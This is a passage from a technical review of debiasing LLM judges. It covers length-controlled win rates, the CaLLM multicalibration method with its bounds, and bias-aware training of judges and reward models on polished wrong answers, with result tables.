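With $b_s=0.5$ and $b_q=1$ per unit, and $\delta=0.3$, the regression subtracts about 0.8 for each unit of length, although 0.3 of that reflects better arguments. Length control can therefore discard legitimate information. It also can't raise the strength effect, because it doesn't change the judge's verdicts.

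The method works well for ranking models and needs no extra calls to the judge. *RainbowPO* reports that the method raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. But voters may like longer answers themselves, and an accurate ranking of models doesn't show that the judge weighs the arguments in any particular answer correctly.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate also depends on each model producing both long and short answers. If every answer in the example had been 200 words longer, the data would determine only the sum $\theta+\phi=0.62$. The 65% win rate could then come from quality, length, or any mixture of the two. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem. One remedy is to ask the model for some shorter or longer answers.

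*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that a developer can still influence the length-controlled win rate by changing the length of a model's answers. When the researchers asked a model based on Llama 3 8B for answers of different lengths, its rate ranged from 23% to 29%. They call this manipulation, but some of the difference may be legitimate, since length can affect how useful an answer is.

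### Correcting many biases at once

Length control deals with a single known feature. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, a method that tries to correct many biases together, including ones nobody has identified. It needs a set of comparisons that people have already judged.

The judge first states its confidence $f_0(X)$ that people would prefer the first of two answers. This confidence is calibrated if, when the judge says 80%, people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. But a judge can be calibrated on average and wrong within particular groups. When the first answer is longer, for example, the judge might say 80% although people prefer that answer only 65% of the time, with the opposite error elsewhere. The paper defines the bias for a group $g$ as

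$$\text{bias}_{g}(f)=\max_I\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y-f(X)\mid g(X)=1,\ f(X)\in I\big]\Big|,$$

where $Y$ is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. $I$ stands for a band of confidence, such as 75% to 85%, and the definition uses the band with the largest error. In the example, the bias is at least 0.15. Multicalibration means making these errors small in many overlapping groups at once.

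CaLLM converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and takes the difference between the two embeddings. It then condenses this difference and appends the judge's confidence. An algorithm called MCGrad uses these numbers to find groups of comparisons in which the judge is systematically too confident or not confident enough, and corrects the confidence. If the judge gives the first answer a 60% chance of being better in a group where it overstates that chance by 15 points, the corrected figure is 45% and the verdict switches to the second answer.

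The paper proves an upper limit on the bias that remains in a group. For each confidence band, the limit is

$$\frac{\alpha\tau_h+P(B_I)\big(\lambda_I\varphi_I+\psi_I\chi_I\big)}{P(g=1,B_I)},$$

and the highest value across the bands applies. $B_I$ means that the confidence falls in band $I$. The term $\alpha\tau_h$ is the error that the calibration procedure tolerates. $\lambda_I$ measures the part of the judge's error that the embeddings don't reveal, and $\varphi_I$ does the same for membership of the group. $\psi_I$ measures how badly a function of the embeddings approximates the group, while $\chi_I$ covers the systematic error still visible in the embeddings plus a penalty for imperfect calibration.

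Because $\lambda_I$ and $\varphi_I$ are multiplied, the method can correct a bias even if the embeddings don't show which pairs belong to the group, provided they show where the judge goes wrong. If they show neither fully, some bias may remain. The limit is also weaker for rare groups, because the denominator is small. When a developer supplies the group, for example by recording which answer is longer, both products become zero and only the tolerated error remains.

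A second theorem concerns accuracy, here meaning agreement with people. If $C$ is the set of comparisons on which the verdict changes, then

$$\text{Acc}(f^*)-\text{Acc}(f_0)\ge \mathbb{E}\big[|2f^*(X)-1|\,\mathbb{1}_{X\in C}\big]-2\alpha(\tau^{\uparrow}+\tau^{\downarrow}).$$

$f^*$ is the corrected confidence, and the last term is the allowance for imperfect calibration. Suppose 10% of verdicts change and the new confidence in each is 60%. With perfect calibration, the new verdicts are right 60% of the time and the verdicts they replace are right 40% of the time, so accuracy rises by $0.10\times0.20$, or 2 percentage points. Imperfect calibration reduces the guaranteed gain and can eliminate it.

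The researchers tested CaLLM with Muse Glimmer 30B as the judge on five datasets of 709 to about 74,000 comparisons. CaLLM reduced calibration error by a median of 64% for groups based on answer order, 60% for length and 46% for whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The other methods, including length control and averaging over both orders, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. Naming the groups reduced CaLLM's remaining error for length by 32% on average. Agreement with people rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest dataset.

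Unlike averaging over orders, CaLLM has the advantage of using human labels, so the researchers also compared it with calibration methods that use labels but apply one correction to all pairs. CaLLM had a lower error than these methods in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, so its use of groups seems to matter. Its results were weaker on small datasets. On RewardBench, where the judge already had little order bias, averaging over both orders reduced that bias more than CaLLM did until the researchers named the groups.

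CaLLM needs only one call to the judge per comparison, half as many as swapping, but it needs embeddings and enough human labels. On MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, the error for order was still 13.4% after correction.

Unlike length control, CaLLM allows length to affect the judge's verdicts. If people prefer longer answers because they contain better explanations, the corrected judge can prefer them too. But it will also copy people's surface preferences. If the labels reward confident wording, CaLLM will fit the judge to that preference instead of removing it.

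Higher agreement with people also doesn't prove that the strength effect has increased. The algorithm takes the embeddings of both answers as input, so it may learn which kinds of text people like without assessing the reasons any better. The researchers note that their definition of bias doesn't identify what causes the judge's errors. A factorial design would show which effect had changed, provided that the people who labeled the answers had assessed the reasons and not just chosen the answer they preferred overall.

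### Training on polished wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues change the judge itself. They start with pairs of answers with a known preference and have GPT-4o write additional wrong answers that contain subtle errors and one conspicuous surface feature, such as references, attractive formatting or a confident tone. GPT-4o then checks that the original better answer is still better, a step that removed 11.9% of the new examples. For biases that come from order or surrounding text, they change the prompt instead.

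They trained two kinds of judge. One writes reasons before its verdict. It first learned from GPT-4o's explanations, with 100 examples for each type of bias, and then received rewards for correct verdicts and a readable format. The other kind is a reward model. Its training minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}},$$

where $s^+$ is the score of the better answer, $s^-$ is the score of the original worse answer, and each $\tilde{s}_i$ is the score of a polished wrong answer. The researchers set $\tau$ to 0.5. If the better answer and one polished wrong answer both score 2 and the original worse answer scores 1, the loss is 0.76. Lowering the polished answer's score to 1 reduces the loss to 0.24.

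The judge can improve in this way by noticing the error or by penalising the polish. The training doesn't distinguish between the two, because all these polished answers are wrong. The results suggest that the judges were at least partly penalising polish.

The table gives the results on JudgeBiasBench. Sensitivity is again the percentage of correct verdicts lost when an alteration favours the worse answer. The last column shows results on JudgeBench, a separate test of difficult cases that have clear right answers.

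| Judge and training | Sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias-aware training | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
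| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

Bias-aware training reduced judges' sensitivity to surface features by much more than ordinary training did. But the judges trained this way were also more accurate on the altered pairs, in which the worse answer was longer, more confident or better formatted, than on the original ones. A judge that ignored these features would do about equally well on both, which suggests that the trained judges had learned to count them against an answer.

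The changed verdicts show the same pattern. For the Qwen2.5-7B judge that writes reasons, the alterations turned about 350 correct verdicts wrong and about 590 wrong ones correct, the latter being nearly half of the verdicts it had got wrong on the original pairs. The sensitivity rate leaves out verdicts that became correct, so a judge can reach a low rate by reversing its bias. A few alterations may also have made the worse answer worse in substance, but this probably doesn't explain the corrected verdicts, because the other judges' accuracy fell on the same pairs.

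Zhou and colleagues' claim that their training preserves general judging ability is roughly true compared with ordinary training, though accuracy on JudgeBench fell by 2.6 to 4.0 points in the three comparisons in the table. The Qwen2.5-7B judge that writes reasons also scored slightly lower on the three other general benchmarks, while the reward models scored slightly higher on all three. Raising the proportion of polished wrong answers didn't reliably reduce sensitivity further. For the judge that writes reasons, going from one per four ordinary pairs to one per ordinary pair lowered agreement on RMB, one of these benchmarks, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

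Training the Qwen2.5-7B reward model on the polished wrong answers with an ordinary pairwise objective may be a better compromise. The model's sensitivity was 14.4%, slightly higher than with the full method, but its accuracy was similar on the original pairs (75.9%) and the altered ones (77.7%), so it was closer to ignoring the features. Its accuracy on JudgeBench was 63.1%, higher than with ordinary training. The similar accuracy on original and altered pairs could still result from opposite biases on different features that cancel out.

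Training takes more resources at the start than writing a new prompt, because it requires GPT-4o's examples and control of the model's weights, and the researchers used eight A100 processors. Once trained, the judge needs no extra calls, so the method suits developers who have to judge many answers. But a judge that penalises references or careful formatting would be a poor source of rewards, because other models trained on those rewards would learn to leave them out.

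In a better training set, surface features such as confident wording would appear as often in right answers as in wrong ones. The judge could not then use them to predict the verdict and would have to find the errors. A test should also include altered pairs in which the better answer has the feature. If a judge's accuracy falls on those pairs, the training has taught it to penalize polished answers instead of favoring them.
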